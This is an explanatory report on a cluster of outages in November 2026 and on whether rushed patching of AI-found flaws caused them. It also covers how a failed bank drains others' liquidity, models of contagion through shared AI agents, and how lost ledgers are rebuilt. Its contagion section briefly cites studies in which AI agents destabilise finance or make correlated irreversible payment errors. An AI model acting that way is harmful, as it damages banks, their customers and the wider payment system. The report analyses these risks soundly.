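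The head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the halt to flights, but the agency was still looking for the root cause, so the finding was provisional. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's manufacturer, said the device had "functioned as programmed by the installer". If so, the fault may lie in how L3Harris set up the router or in how the older network responded to it.

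The Wall Street Journal reported that most of the organisations blamed upgrades that had gone wrong. Changes to working systems are a common cause of outages. The Rogers, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike failures all followed such changes, and nobody blamed AI for those. To show that AI was the deciding factor in November, investigators would need evidence that it had led to more changes or more rushed ones.

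### Attack, coincidence or old equipment?

Many people suspected an attack. Mullin said he was 98% certain there had not been one, and none of the seven organisations reported an intruder. The FBI helped test the FAA's routers (Kite, 2026, *FAA ground stop*), presumably to check for tampering.

The one confirmed break-in that week was at Optimizely, a company whose tools test changes to websites. On 16 November someone exploited a flaw there and added harmful code to some customers' projects. Optimizely removed the code that day and said the attack had affected fewer than 5% of its customers. The break-in looked very different from the seven outages, and nobody has linked it to them.

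Americans filed 6.4 million reports on Downdetector in the seven days to 17 November, four times the usual number. The site counted four large outages that week, meaning outages that each drew more than 50,000 US reports about a single company in a day. It normally counts slightly more than one a week, though large outages have become less common since about 2022. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, thinks the timing of the November outages was mostly coincidence.

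If large outages occurred independently at an average of 1.1 a week, the chance of four or more in any given week would be 1 − e^−1.1 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1²/2 + 1.1³/6), or about 2.6%, which is roughly one such week every nine months. In the previous year, two weeks had more than four. A cluster of this size could therefore happen by chance.

However, the calculation cannot rule out a shared cause, because Downdetector counts complaints and does not record what caused each failure. It also misses systems the public does not use, such as NSANet.

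The new router is a better explanation for the failure that halted flights that Friday than the age of the FAA's equipment. Officials blamed old equipment. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy pointed to L3Harris's work on outdated technology at a remote site. Age can explain why a system is fragile, but the FAA's equipment had been old for years before it failed.

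Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that the outages were linked to each other or to a malicious actor. Clayton said organisations were repairing flaws on a much larger scale than before. Both statements can be true, because seven organisations could have had separate technical faults while several were under the same pressure to make changes quickly.

### How pressure to patch can cause failures without shared software

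The computers in the CrowdStrike outage all ran the same program, which made it a common-mode failure. In November, each organisation broke something different, on a different day. Grech suggests that they shared a fast pace of patching instead, though he calls this an unproven hypothesis.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose 50 large institutions each install 20 patches a week, and each patch has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a major outage. The group can expect one such outage about every 50 weeks (50 × 20 ÷ 50,000 = 0.02 a week). Suppose AI tools then uncover many new flaws, and the institutions each install eight times as many patches. They have less time to test each patch, so each is three times as likely to cause an outage.

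The expected number of outages rises 24-fold, to about one every two weeks. The chance of three or more in the same week rises far more, from about 1 in 760,000 to about 1 in 77. This can happen even if no two institutions share any software. These figures are invented, and the real chance that a patch causes a major outage is unknown.

Microsoft combines many repairs into one monthly update, so the growth in its updates does not mean that customers install eight times as many patches. But a larger update changes more code and gives staff more to test. Installing even a sound patch can cause trouble. Staff often have to take a server out of service to update it, which leaves less spare capacity, and an old server may then fail to restart because of an earlier change that nobody noticed.

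Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, said that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, also attributed some of the outages to a "deluge of patches". His company sells protection against attacks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

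The timing of the outages is a problem for the hypothesis. Microsoft released its record update in October, and the urgent PHP warning came on 21 October, yet Downdetector recorded relatively few large outages that month. Organisations may have spent several weeks testing the patches before installing them on their most important systems, which would have delayed any failures until November. The NSA's outage, nearly four weeks after the PHP warning, is consistent with such a delay, but a single case is weak evidence. The organisations' own records of what they changed and when would be better evidence.

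Steinhauer expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as organisations repair their older software. He compares the disruption from patching to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is inconvenient but much better than letting the bridge collapse. If he is right, outages caused by patching should become less common, although more capable AI models could keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

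### How the public reacted

*Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the outages set off panic buying. The scale of the buying is unclear. Panic buying can happen without a real shortage, because shoppers who expect others to stock up have a reason to buy first. If enough people do this, they can empty the shelves even when deliveries are normal.

Unproven theories about hacking also spread widely. Grech describes viral videos that presented the outages as part of a cyberwar with Iran, with no evidence for the connection. The operators' brief statements made speculation easier. A Chase customer who could not send money learned only that there was a software bug, and the NSA's first statement mentioned maintenance but not the patch.

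Officials tried to reassure people mainly by denying that there had been an attack. President Trump told reporters, "It's life." Members of Congress questioned Mullin about the outages at a hearing, and Warner warned that AI was advancing faster than people could manage its consequences.

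## How would a failure spread from one institution to the rest?

A technical fault at one bank can become a financial problem for others. The bank stops sending payments, and banks that were expecting the money run short of liquidity. Customers and lenders then take their money out of any bank they have begun to doubt, including some whose computers are working. The effect on the other banks is much the same whether or not AI caused the original fault.

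Failures often stop spreading early. When the TARGET payment system failed in February 2025, large payments in euros stopped for most of a day, but no bank run followed. One reason may be that the whole ledger froze, so no bank lost reserves to another. A fault at a single bank is different because other banks keep paying into it and lose reserves.

### How one bank can drain the others

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, is the American counterpart of Britain's RTGS. It moves money on the sender's instruction alone, so a bank whose computers have failed can keep receiving money that it cannot pay out. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) compare such a bank to a black hole for liquidity.

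Suppose four banks, A, B, C and D, each start the day with reserves of 20 and pay 30 a day to each of the other three. Every bank pays out 90 and receives 90, so its reserves end the day unchanged. One morning Bank A finds that it can receive payments but not send them. Bank B still pays out 90 but receives only 60, from C and D. It loses 30 over the day, which uses up its reserves and leaves it short by 10. The same happens to C and D. The 90 that B, C and D lost is now at Bank A, which ends the day with 110 but cannot send any of it out.

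The shortage can spread if banks react by delaying payments. If B covers its shortfall by holding back 10 that it owes C, then C is short by 20. The outcome depends on how the three healthy banks respond:

| What the three healthy banks do | Payments made, out of the usual 360 | Each healthy bank at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone as usual | 270 | Short by 10 |
| Pay each other but not Bank A | 180 | Has its usual 20 |
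| Pay nobody | 0 | Has its usual 20 |

Healthy banks can protect themselves by paying everyone except Bank A, but only if they know which bank has the fault. If they know only that some money has not arrived, they may stop paying anyone, which economists call liquidity hoarding. They keep their reserves, but their customers' wages, invoices and house purchases go unpaid.

The damage grows faster than the length of the fault, because reserves absorb part of the first day's loss and none of the later ones. If the healthy banks keep paying as usual, each is short by 10 after one day, 40 after two and 130 after five (30 × 5 − 20). A fault that lasts five days instead of one therefore causes a shortage 13 times as large.

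### From a shortage to a run

In an ordinary bank run, customers hurry because those who withdraw first get all their money and those who come later may not. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a technical failure can weaken this motive, because customers gain nothing by being first if the bank can't pay anyone.

When part of a bank fails, customers may also withdraw money from the parts that still work, or from other banks. Suppose a company has deposits at ten banks and hears that one of them has lost control of its payment system, but doesn't know which one. Moving its money out of all ten is a sensible precaution for the company. If many companies do the same, the nine banks without the fault also face withdrawals.

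Professional lenders can act faster than households. Many banks borrow from other financial firms for a few days at a time, and those firms can decline to renew the loans. In the New York study, banks that relied more on such funding were more likely to run short when a large bank stopped paying. These banks also tended to have more capital and more assets they could sell quickly, which would give them some protection.

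AI systems that manage money could speed up the withdrawals. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of AI agents produced financial instability. An ECB simulation suggests that the danger depends partly on the kind of AI that investors use.

A bank that is short of liquidity may still be solvent, meaning that its assets are worth more than its debts. It has lost nothing if the missing payments arrive the next day, but if they never arrive, perhaps because the failed bank has lost its records, the shortage becomes a loss. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated that after a single day, this loss would be at least 37% of tier-1 capital for the hardest-hit 5% of affected banks. Tier-1 capital is mainly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

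### Three real cases

On 21 November 1985, a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds. The bank cleared trades for bond dealers, receiving bonds from sellers and passing them on to buyers. Each time bonds arrived, the Federal Reserve's system automatically took the payment from the bank's account, but the bank could collect from the buyer only when it delivered the bonds. Bonds kept arriving all day, so the bank kept paying without being able to collect. That night it borrowed $22.6 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, against about $36 billion of collateral. The next day it fixed the fault and repaid the loan, which cost about $5 million in interest.

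In this case the bank with the fault ran short of cash because it could not deliver bonds, while the firms it traded with had more than usual. A bank that could not send money would instead leave the others short. The Federal Reserve took little risk in lending, because the bank held valuable bonds that it had already agreed to sell.

ICBC, China's largest bank, had a similar problem 38 years later. On 8 November 2023, ransomware hit its New York brokerage, ICBC Financial Services, which settles trades in US government bonds for other firms. The brokerage disconnected the affected systems and could no longer settle trades normally. According to Reuters, it temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the successor to the Bank of New York, and ICBC put in money to cover the debt. Bloomberg reported that a messenger carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick.

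The brokerage's $9 billion debt was many times its capital. A firm with the same debt but no rich parent company might have needed a central bank loan, which brokers cannot always get. The market for US government bonds kept working, partly because clients could send trades through other firms.

These two cases show how a single firm coped, but not how far the effects reached. The best evidence on that comes from an attack that forced a company supplying technology to many banks offline for several days. Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, used confidential daily data to trace its effects. Banks that relied on the supplier could send fewer payments, but the banks' and the supplier's plans for working without their usual systems reduced this effect by more than half. Large banks did better than small ones.

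Banks that did not use the supplier then received less money than they expected, as Kotidis and Schreft explained in *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), an earlier version of the study. Those with enough reserves drew on them. Among the others, smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends against collateral, and larger ones borrowed from other banks. This let the banks keep making their own payments, and the shortage spread no further.

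The attack went through the first two steps but stopped before the third. This was only one event, though, and the banks that ran short were able to borrow. AI played no reported part in any of the three cases.

### What US payment data suggest about a larger failure

No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic failure of the American financial system, so Eisenbach and colleagues simulated one using the payments that banks sent over Fedwire in 2018, about $2.8 trillion a day. The five most active banks together sent almost half of that value. The researchers selected each of the five in turn and recalculated every bank's closing reserves for each of 250 days, as if the selected bank had received money normally but sent none. In the basic version, every other bank made the same payments it had really made that day.

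The researchers counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. A standard deviation measures how much the reserves normally vary. For example, a bank with average reserves of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $0.5 billion would count as impaired if its reserves ended the day below $9 billion. An impaired bank has unusually low reserves compared with its own recent average, but it may still have plenty to pay its bills.

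On average, the failure of one large bank impaired about 6% of the other institutions. These were mostly big banks, and together they held 38% of banking assets. Their average share of assets ranged from 22% to 55%, depending on which of the five banks failed. The final version of the study, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), puts the overall average at 31%. The 38% figure may include the failed bank's own assets, because the working paper gives a little over 30% in a later calculation that leaves them out.

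The effects were uneven across the country. In Ohio, where a few banks at the centre of the payment network hold many of the deposits, an average of 53% of the banking sector was impaired. The effects also depended on the day, and were about 63% greater on the worst day for each bank than on an average day.

Eisenbach and colleagues then modeled how the other banks might react, assuming that a bank would stop paying for the rest of the day once its payments exceeded its receipts by more than they had at any moment in 2018. The number of impaired banks hardly changed, because a bank that stops paying protects its own reserves while reducing another bank's. But many more payments failed, between 5% and 35% of the day's total by value, including those of the bank that failed first.

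The study also puts the missing payments at more than 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. That is only about 7% of Fedwire's normal daily total, which in 2018 was roughly 35 times American output of about $82 billion per working day. Most of the missing payments were transfers between financial firms, not payments by ordinary businesses to their suppliers. Banks can probably handle a few very large transfers by hand more easily than many small ones.

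If the large bank stayed down for five days and nobody intervened, the money needed to bring all the impaired banks back to their thresholds rose from $122 billion to about $1 trillion. By the fifth day, 37% of institutions had overdrawn their reserve accounts. In practice, the Federal Reserve would step in well before then, so the $1 trillion is better read as the size of the rescue that might be needed.

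The researchers also assumed that a company serving several large and medium-sized banks had failed. In that scenario, banks with 60% of all assets were impaired, including the company's own clients. On 23 of the 250 days, a group of banks with under $10 billion in assets each could have impaired at least one of the five most active banks by failing at the same time. The count rose to 180 days when the group could also include small American branches of foreign banks, which handle very large payments for their size. A supplier that serves only small banks may therefore still matter to the whole system.

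Losing a system that nets payments, such as the private American network CHIPS, would cause a different kind of shortage, in which all the member banks need more money at once even though none has lost any. If CHIPS failed and its members sent the same payments one by one over Fedwire, they would have to make extra payments worth about three times their reserves.

### Why the same fault does more harm in a crisis

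Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, repeated the simulation with payments from 2020, when the start of the COVID-19 pandemic caused panic in financial markets early in the year. Banks made more payments because their customers were trading more, and the five largest banks handled a bigger share of the payments. At the worst point, in early March, the failure of a large bank would have impaired about 60% of the network, measured by share of payments, compared with an average of about 40% for the year. If banks had hoarded liquidity, the value of failed payments would have been almost three times as high in March as in the other months.

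Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "double coincidence" for a cyberattack that succeeds during a financial crisis. He argues that a successful attack on a calm day is an expensive operational problem, but that on a day such as 16 March 2020, uncertainty about payments and failed settlements would deepen the existing crisis.

An accident is unlikely to coincide with a financial crisis, but an attacker can wait for one. AI-driven failures might also be more common during crises even without an attacker, because busy markets put more load on the shared models and computers that banks use.

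### Models of contagion through shared AI

Fedwire data can show what happens after a bank stops paying, but not how likely a faulty AI system is to make it stop. Two papers from 2026 try to model that earlier step.

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, built a computer model of 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime. All the suppliers and banks are invented, and the largest supplier serves 194 of the banks. An attacker compromises one supplier, and the damage then spreads as follows:

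1. Each day, a compromised supplier has a 10% chance of infecting any other supplier with which it shares a customer. It also has an 18% chance of recovering.
2. Compromised suppliers gradually impair the banks they serve.
3. A seriously impaired bank causes losses at other banks that are financially exposed to it.
4. A bank defaults when these losses exceed nearly all of its capital.

When the attack began at one of the most important suppliers, an average of 128 banks were impaired at the peak and 8 defaulted. For a supplier of medium importance, 71 were impaired and one or two defaulted. Attacking ten minor suppliers at once impaired only about 27 banks and caused almost no losses. In the model, the number of banks that depend on one supplier matters more than the number of suppliers an attacker reaches. Doubling the time that suppliers took to install patches also raised the number of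 impaired banks, from 128 to 152.

The model's assumptions make a large cascade almost certain. The average supplier shares a customer with 41 others and, once compromised, can infect each of them at a rate of 0.10 per day. It stays infectious for about 5.6 days (1 ÷ 0.18), so it would infect about 23 others (41 × 0.10 ÷ 0.18) if they were all still healthy. But a real supplier does not infect another just because both sell to the same bank. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks spread through shared code and login systems, which would connect far fewer suppliers.

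The model's link between faulty AI and unpaid debts is also doubtful. In the model, if a bank is 50% impaired, another bank with $100 million of exposure to it loses $27.5 million (100 × 0.55 × 0.5). But a bank whose fraud checks have stopped working can normally still repay what it owes. The model's impaired banks never recover or switch to a backup, whereas backup plans more than halved the effect of the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied. Leytes warns readers not to treat any of the numbers as a forecast for a real institution.

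*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses mathematical theory to study the problem. Its main result is that adding more banks or AI agents does not dilute the risk from a model they all share. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

Suppose 100 banks each use an AI agent that makes a serious error on 1% of days. If the agents run on unrelated models, an average of one bank a day has an error, and the chance that ten or more have one on the same day is about 1 in 13 million. If all the errors come from one shared model, the average is still one bank a day, but no bank has an error on 99% of days and all 100 have one on the remaining 1%. A system with 1,000 banks sharing that model would be no safer, because they would all still have errors on the same days.

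Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. Their conclusion is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, such as a Fedwire payment, which is final as soon as the Federal Reserve processes it. The conclusion is weaker for actions that staff can check or reverse, such as a loan decision or a payment that the bank holds overnight. Their proof assumes that human review cannot stop the irreversible action in time. That assumption fits an agent with full control of payments, which few banks allow.

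Using different models may not stop a failure from spreading. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that share no model can still move together if they respond to each other. If each agent relies more on the others' behaviour when markets are under stress, one agent's mistake can influence the rest.

### How many failures does one failure cause?

Nagaraj and Lee also use a Hawkes process, a mathematical description of events that trigger more events. Seismologists use the same idea for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Suppose each failure triggers n others on average. The first failure causes n more, those cause n² more, and so on, so the expected total is T = 1 + n + n² + n³ + … Multiplying this by n gives the same series without the initial 1, so T − nT = 1 and T = 1/(1 − n).

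| Failures that each failure triggers, on average (n) | Expected total, including the first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

The formula works only when n is less than 1. At 1 or above, the chain can keep growing until it runs out of banks to affect. Just below 1, small changes in n have a large effect on the expected total. Raising n from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10. A regulator who could measure n only roughly in this higher range would have little idea how large a cascade to expect.

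If a shared fault makes m banks fail at the start, the expected total number of failures is m/(1 − n). With 20 initial failures and n = 0.5, the expected total is 40. Central bank loans could reduce n to almost zero, but the first 20 banks would still have failed. Fewer banks would fail at the start if fewer depended on the same component.

Nobody has measured n for AI-driven failures. It varies with how much liquidity banks have and how quickly others help them. In the attack on the technology supplier, it was presumably well below 1, since the banks that ran short borrowed enough to avoid passing the problem on.

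The evidence on contagion is therefore strongest for payments and weakest for AI:

| Work | Based on real data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Kotidis and Schreft | The attack, the payments and the banks' borrowing | Little, beyond the usual statistical assumptions |
| Eisenbach and colleagues | Payments and reserves in 2018 and 2020 | The failure itself, the threshold for impairment and how banks react |
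| Leytes | None; all data are synthetic | The network, the chance of infection and the losses |
| Nagaraj and Lee | None; the numbers are illustrative | How agents fail and influence each other |

### What stops a cascade in practice

Central bank lending is the most direct remedy. In the four-bank example, a central bank could lend 10 each to B, C and D to replace the liquidity stuck at Bank A. Those three banks could then pay everyone as usual, and would repay the loans once Bank A's computers worked again and it sent the money it owed. The 1985 loan had the same purpose, although it went to the bank with the fault.

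Lending can also help before anything fails. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve bought large quantities of bonds and lent heavily to calm the markets. This left banks with much larger reserves, and the simulated effect of a large bank's failure fell sharply during the month, which Eisenbach and colleagues describe as an unintended benefit. Banks with ample reserves also have less reason to hoard money when a payment fails to arrive.

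But the Federal Reserve lends to banks only against collateral. If a failure lasted several days, banks might need to borrow more than their available collateral allows. Loans also take time to arrange. If an AI-driven failure affected hundreds of small banks, central bank staff would have to deal with all of them on the same day, possibly while some of the banks could not communicate normally.

Longer opening hours give banks time to make late payments on the day they are due. During the attack on the technology supplier, the Federal Reserve gave banks more time to submit payments, according to Kotidis and Schreft. Banks used the extra time, which helped to prevent further contagion. An extension can allow a bank with a six-hour fault to pay that same day, but it does little for a bank whose systems will be down for a week.

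Authorities can also reduce uncertainty by naming the affected banks or confirming that others are sound. In the four-bank example, the healthy banks could protect themselves once they knew that Bank A was the one in trouble. However, a bank under attack may not know for some time how far the damage extends, and an early assurance that proved wrong would make later ones harder to believe. Regulators could also suspend rules on minimum liquidity, so that banks don't hold back payments just to comply with them. As a last resort, a government could close all the banks for a day or more. That would prevent a run, but it would stop everyone's payments even if only a few banks had a fault.

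Eisenbach and colleagues suggest an emergency processor that could make payments for a bank whose own systems had failed. This would address the original fault, so other banks would not run short of funds. Fedwire already offers a limited version, but it can quickly handle only some priority payments. The ECB's emergency channel was similarly limited in 2025, when only a few dozen payments got through.

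An emergency processor would still need to know whom to pay. If a fault had damaged the failed bank's records, the staff would not know which customers the money belonged to, however much the central bank put into the bank's account.

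## Could records of deposits and debts be lost?

A bank can lose records of deposits and debts, but the known losses have mostly been partial, and the debts normally remain legally valid. The harm from a failure depends on whether it makes the records unreachable, destroys them or alters them.

| Harm | What customers notice | Does a live copy at a second site help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | They cannot pay or see a balance, but the entries are intact | Yes, if the second site works |
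| Destroyed | Some entries are missing, or the bank cannot tell them their balance | Yes, if a machine or building fails, but not if a command deletes the data |
| Altered | Perhaps nothing, because the bank keeps working with false figures | No |

Most of the outages in earlier sections only made records unreachable. Sometimes a bank can reach its own records but not someone else's. After a fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025, banks could not check resident registration cards against the government's database. According to Asia Economy's *Resident Registration Cards Still Unusable*, people who wanted to open an account or apply for a mortgage had to show a driving licence or another document instead.

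Altered records can do harm for longer because nobody may be looking for the problem. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *A Review of Past Cyber Incidents Involving Financial Institutions* describes thieves who raised the balances of real accounts between 2013 and 2015 and took only the extra money, so each balance returned to its original amount. In 2016, thieves who stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank also deleted records of their transfer requests. Lee's *'Computer Manipulation as if Repaying Card Debt'* reports that employees of the South Korean bank Nonghyup falsified debt records between August 2016 and March 2018, making it look as if they or their relatives had paid their card bills when they actually paid them later.

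### Why a live copy can repeat the damage

Large South Korean banks keep a recovery centre, a second data centre that continuously copies the first. *A study for improving database recovery ratio of Disaster Recovery System* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2014) describes the process. When a customer makes a payment, the main centre writes the entry to its own storage and sends it to the recovery centre. The main centre treats the transaction as complete only after the recovery centre has written the same entry and returned a confirmation. If the main building burns down, the recovery centre should have every completed transaction.

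The recovery centre copies whatever the main centre writes. If a command deletes accounts or enters a false balance at the main centre, the same change is made at the recovery centre, whether the command came from an attacker, a tired engineer or an AI agent. The European Central Bank hesitated to switch sites during the TARGET outage because of this copying.

If a bank's account records are deleted, it has to restore them from a backup, a separate copy made earlier. It can then use a log of every later change to repeat those changes and bring the accounts up to date. If the log is also lost, the bank can only restore the accounts as they were at the last backup.

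False entries are harder to undo. Suppose a faulty program starts changing balances on 1 March and staff notice on 20 March. Every backup since 1 March contains some of the errors, but any earlier backup lacks at least 19 days of genuine payments. Staff would have to separate the false changes from the real ones. Checking the bank's totals may not help, because moving £50 from one account to another leaves the total unchanged. Customer complaints may reveal only some of the errors, because someone who gained £50 may not report it.

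### What Nonghyup, Sepah and Daejeon lost

An attack on Nonghyup on 12 April 2011 destroyed 273 of the bank's 587 servers, according to *NK launched cyber attack on Nonghyup* (Kim, 2011). Prosecutors blamed North Korea, but some security experts thought the evidence was too weak. Customers could not withdraw or transfer money, and only some services were back after three days. The attack also wiped the logs. Nonghyup could restore its databases to the last backup but would have struggled to recover data recorded after that, Kim and colleagues explain.

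Reports differ on whether any of the loss was permanent. *S. Korea bank probed over 'cyber-attack' shutdown* (Jung, 2011) reported that the failure had "temporarily deleted" the records of some of Nonghyup's 5.4 million card customers, so the bank could not bill them or pay retailers. According to the Carnegie review, the attack destroyed some of these records. Electronic Payments International quoted a source who said that, even after the network returned, some customers could not find out how much money they had or how much they owed on their cards. Jung was writing six days after the attack, too early to know what the bank would recover. Nonghyup may have rebuilt some of the destroyed records later, in which case all three reports could be right.

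Iran's Bank Sepah lost the use of both its main data centre and its recovery site on 17 June 2025, during the war between Iran and Israel. The most detailed account comes from Hamidreza Amouzegar, an engineer at the banking software company Dotin, whom Iran International quotes in *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025). The data at the main centre appeared to be corrupted, and engineers found the same damage at the recovery site. They rebuilt the system from partial offline backups and had basic card services working by 20 June.

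Amouzegar said losing one day meant more than 30 million transactions had "vanished". Sepah handled over a billion transactions a month, or about 33 million a day, so his figure looks like an average day's volume rather than a count of missing entries. The figure may also include payments that customers could not make because the bank was down. Amouzegar's company makes the portable data centre that processed card payments during the recovery, so he had a reason to stress how bad things were without it.

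He dated the full recovery to 27 June. But two days later, Iran International's *Banking disruptions persist in Iran after cyberattacks target Sepah, Pasargad* reported that online banking and cash machines were still largely down, and cited a local report that malware was preventing backups from being restored. According to The Algemeiner's *Suspected Israeli Hackers Claim to Destroy Data at Iran's Bank Sepah*, the hacker group Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the bank's data, but Reuters could not verify the claim at the time. If Amouzegar is right about the offline backups, not all of the data was destroyed.

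The fire at the data centre in Daejeon began by accident on 26 September 2025, when one of the lithium-ion batteries that workers were moving out of a computer room ignited. All 709 government systems in the centre stopped, and the last was restored after 95 days, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). Financial News reported in *BAI* (2026) that state auditors later put the total damage at about 351 billion won, nearly six times the centre's first estimate.

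The fire destroyed 96 systems, 95 of which had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception was G-Drive, where officials kept 858 terabytes of working files. About 191,000 officials in 74 agencies lost what they had stored there, as Asia Economy reported. The centre had made no outside copy because G-Drive's storage was too large and slow. Red Hot Cyber reports that backup drives existed but were in the same building and also burned.

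Formally approved documents survived in a separate system called Onnara, according to Asia Economy's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. Drafts and individual working files had no such protection. Similarly, a bank probably protects its ledger well, but the email in which an employee agreed to let a borrower skip three payments may be on an ordinary office drive.

AI played no reported part in any of the three cases.

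### Does a debt disappear with its record?

Deleting a ledger entry does not cancel a debt, because the borrower's promise to repay is still binding. Likewise, a bank that loses the record of a deposit still owes the customer the money. But if the two sides disagree, whoever claims the money has to prove how much is owed.

American law has a rule for lost promissory notes, which are one version of this problem. A promissory note is a signed promise to pay, and most American mortgages include one. Lenders can sell these notes, and the buyer can then demand payment. A borrower who pays someone without the note therefore risks having to pay again if the real holder appears.

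Section 3-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with small differences, allows a lender to enforce a note it no longer has. In the version in the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-309*, the lender has to meet three conditions:

1. It had the right to enforce the note when the note went missing, or it acquired ownership from someone who had that right.
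2. It did not lose the note by transferring it or through a lawful seizure.
3. It cannot reasonably get the note back, for example because a fire destroyed it or nobody can find it.

The lender must also prove the note's terms. Under the text published by the Maine Legislature, the court still cannot rule for the lender unless it finds that the borrower is adequately protected against a second claim. The official comment in Justia's *2022 Colorado Code* (2022) explains that the risk of such a claim varies. If the lost note was payable to whoever held it, a stranger could well demand the money. The risk is much lower if the note named the lender and the lender never signed it over to anyone.

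States differ on whether a buyer can enforce a note that the seller lost before the sale. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-309* has older wording, which requires the person enforcing the note to have possessed it when it was lost. *The Marketability of Loans Under Alabama Law* (2002) discusses a 1997 federal case, Joslin, in which the court read such wording literally and refused to let the buyer enforce the note. Nebraska's newer wording allows the buyer to enforce it. The difference could matter after a large failure, because a bank in trouble may need to sell its loans quickly.

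The foreclosure crisis that followed the American housing crash of 2007 tested these rules. Lenders had sold mortgages several times and bundled them into securities, and had not always updated the paperwork. In October 2007 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed 14 foreclosure cases because Deutsche Bank had not shown that it owned the loans when it sued. The borrowers still owed the money, and the bank could sue again with better evidence. Elsewhere, employees of mortgage companies signed thousands of sworn statements about loans without checking the files, a practice known as robo-signing. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion over this and other abuses.

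Those lenders were missing paper documents but generally still had computer records of what borrowers had paid. Such records can also help prove a lost note. *Chapter 4-8 Standing to Enforce a Lost Note* explains that a bank's witness can testify that the bank would normally have recorded any sale or transfer. A digital failure could instead leave a bank with the signed note safe in a vault but no payment history. A lender that lost both would be in serious difficulty. Card debts and overdrafts usually have no promissory note, so the lender would need other evidence of the agreement and the spending.

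### Rebuilding a ledger from outside evidence

After the Daejeon fire, officials tried to rebuild some lost files from copies on their own computers, correspondence and paper archives, according to Red Hot Cyber. A bank could rebuild its ledger in a similar way, and it would have better records to work from because most payments also leave a record with someone else.

The bank would start from the last balance it trusts, then add the money that came in and subtract the money that went out. For example, suppose the last good backup, from Monday night, shows that a customer had £1,200. On Tuesday there were five entries, all of which the bank has lost:

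| Tuesday's entry | Amount | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | +£2,000 | The employer and its bank |
| Groceries, paid by card | −£40 | Visa and the shop's acquirer |
| Rent | −£900 | The landlord's bank |
| Cash from another bank's machine | −£100 | The machine's operator |
| Transfer to a sister at the same bank | −£150 | No other institution |

The correct balance is £2,010, but the outside records add up to £2,160 because they leave out the £150 transfer to the sister. Her rebuilt balance is £150 too low for the same reason. The errors cancel out, so the bank's total deposits look right even though both balances are wrong.

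Transfers between customers of the same bank are therefore among the hardest entries to recover. Records of cash paid in at a branch are also hard to recover, unless the customer kept a receipt or the branch kept a paper slip. The bank's own decisions, such as a refund or a new overdraft limit, may not be recorded anywhere else. Interest and standard fees are easier to recover because the bank can recalculate them once it knows the balances.

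Statements are most useful for older entries, and customers who downloaded or printed them have copies that a failure at the bank would not affect. A statement that exists only in the bank's app may disappear with the ledger. The bank also has to be careful with customers' evidence, because a genuine statement from last month does not show what the customer withdrew last week, and AI tools have made convincing forgeries easier to produce.

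A loan's contract gives a good first estimate of the debt. A £200,000 mortgage at a fixed 5% over 25 years has a monthly payment of M = Pr/(1 − (1 + r)^−n), where P is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate and n is the number of payments. Here r is 0.05/12 and n is 300, so M is about £1,169. If the borrower has made all 60 payments due in the first five years, the debt is M × (1 − (1 + r)^−240)/r, or about £177,160. The borrower's statements from another bank could show whether any payments were missed or unusually large.

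Credit bureaus, the companies that collect lenders' reports on borrowers, could provide a second check. Lenders usually report monthly, so the latest figure may be several weeks old. The figure also comes from the lender, so if someone altered the lender's ledger in March, the bureau's April figure may be wrong too, although its February figure could help show when the change happened. A land register can normally confirm only that the lender has a claim on the house, not how much is owed.

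The number of entries makes all of this slow. If a bank lost 33 million transactions, about one day's worth at Sepah, and software could match 99.9% of them to outside records, staff would still have 33,000 to investigate. At ten minutes each, that is 5,500 hours, or about one 40-hour week for 140 people. Other banks would also have to hand over their records promptly, which they might not be able to do if the same failure had hit them.

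### Who pays while a balance is in dispute?

Jung reported that Nonghyup had promised to compensate its customers fully for their losses. By then, about 310,000 customers had complained and nearly 1,000 had asked for compensation. Retailers had to wait for their card payments in the meantime, and a promise to pay later does not help a shop that needs the money for this week's wages.

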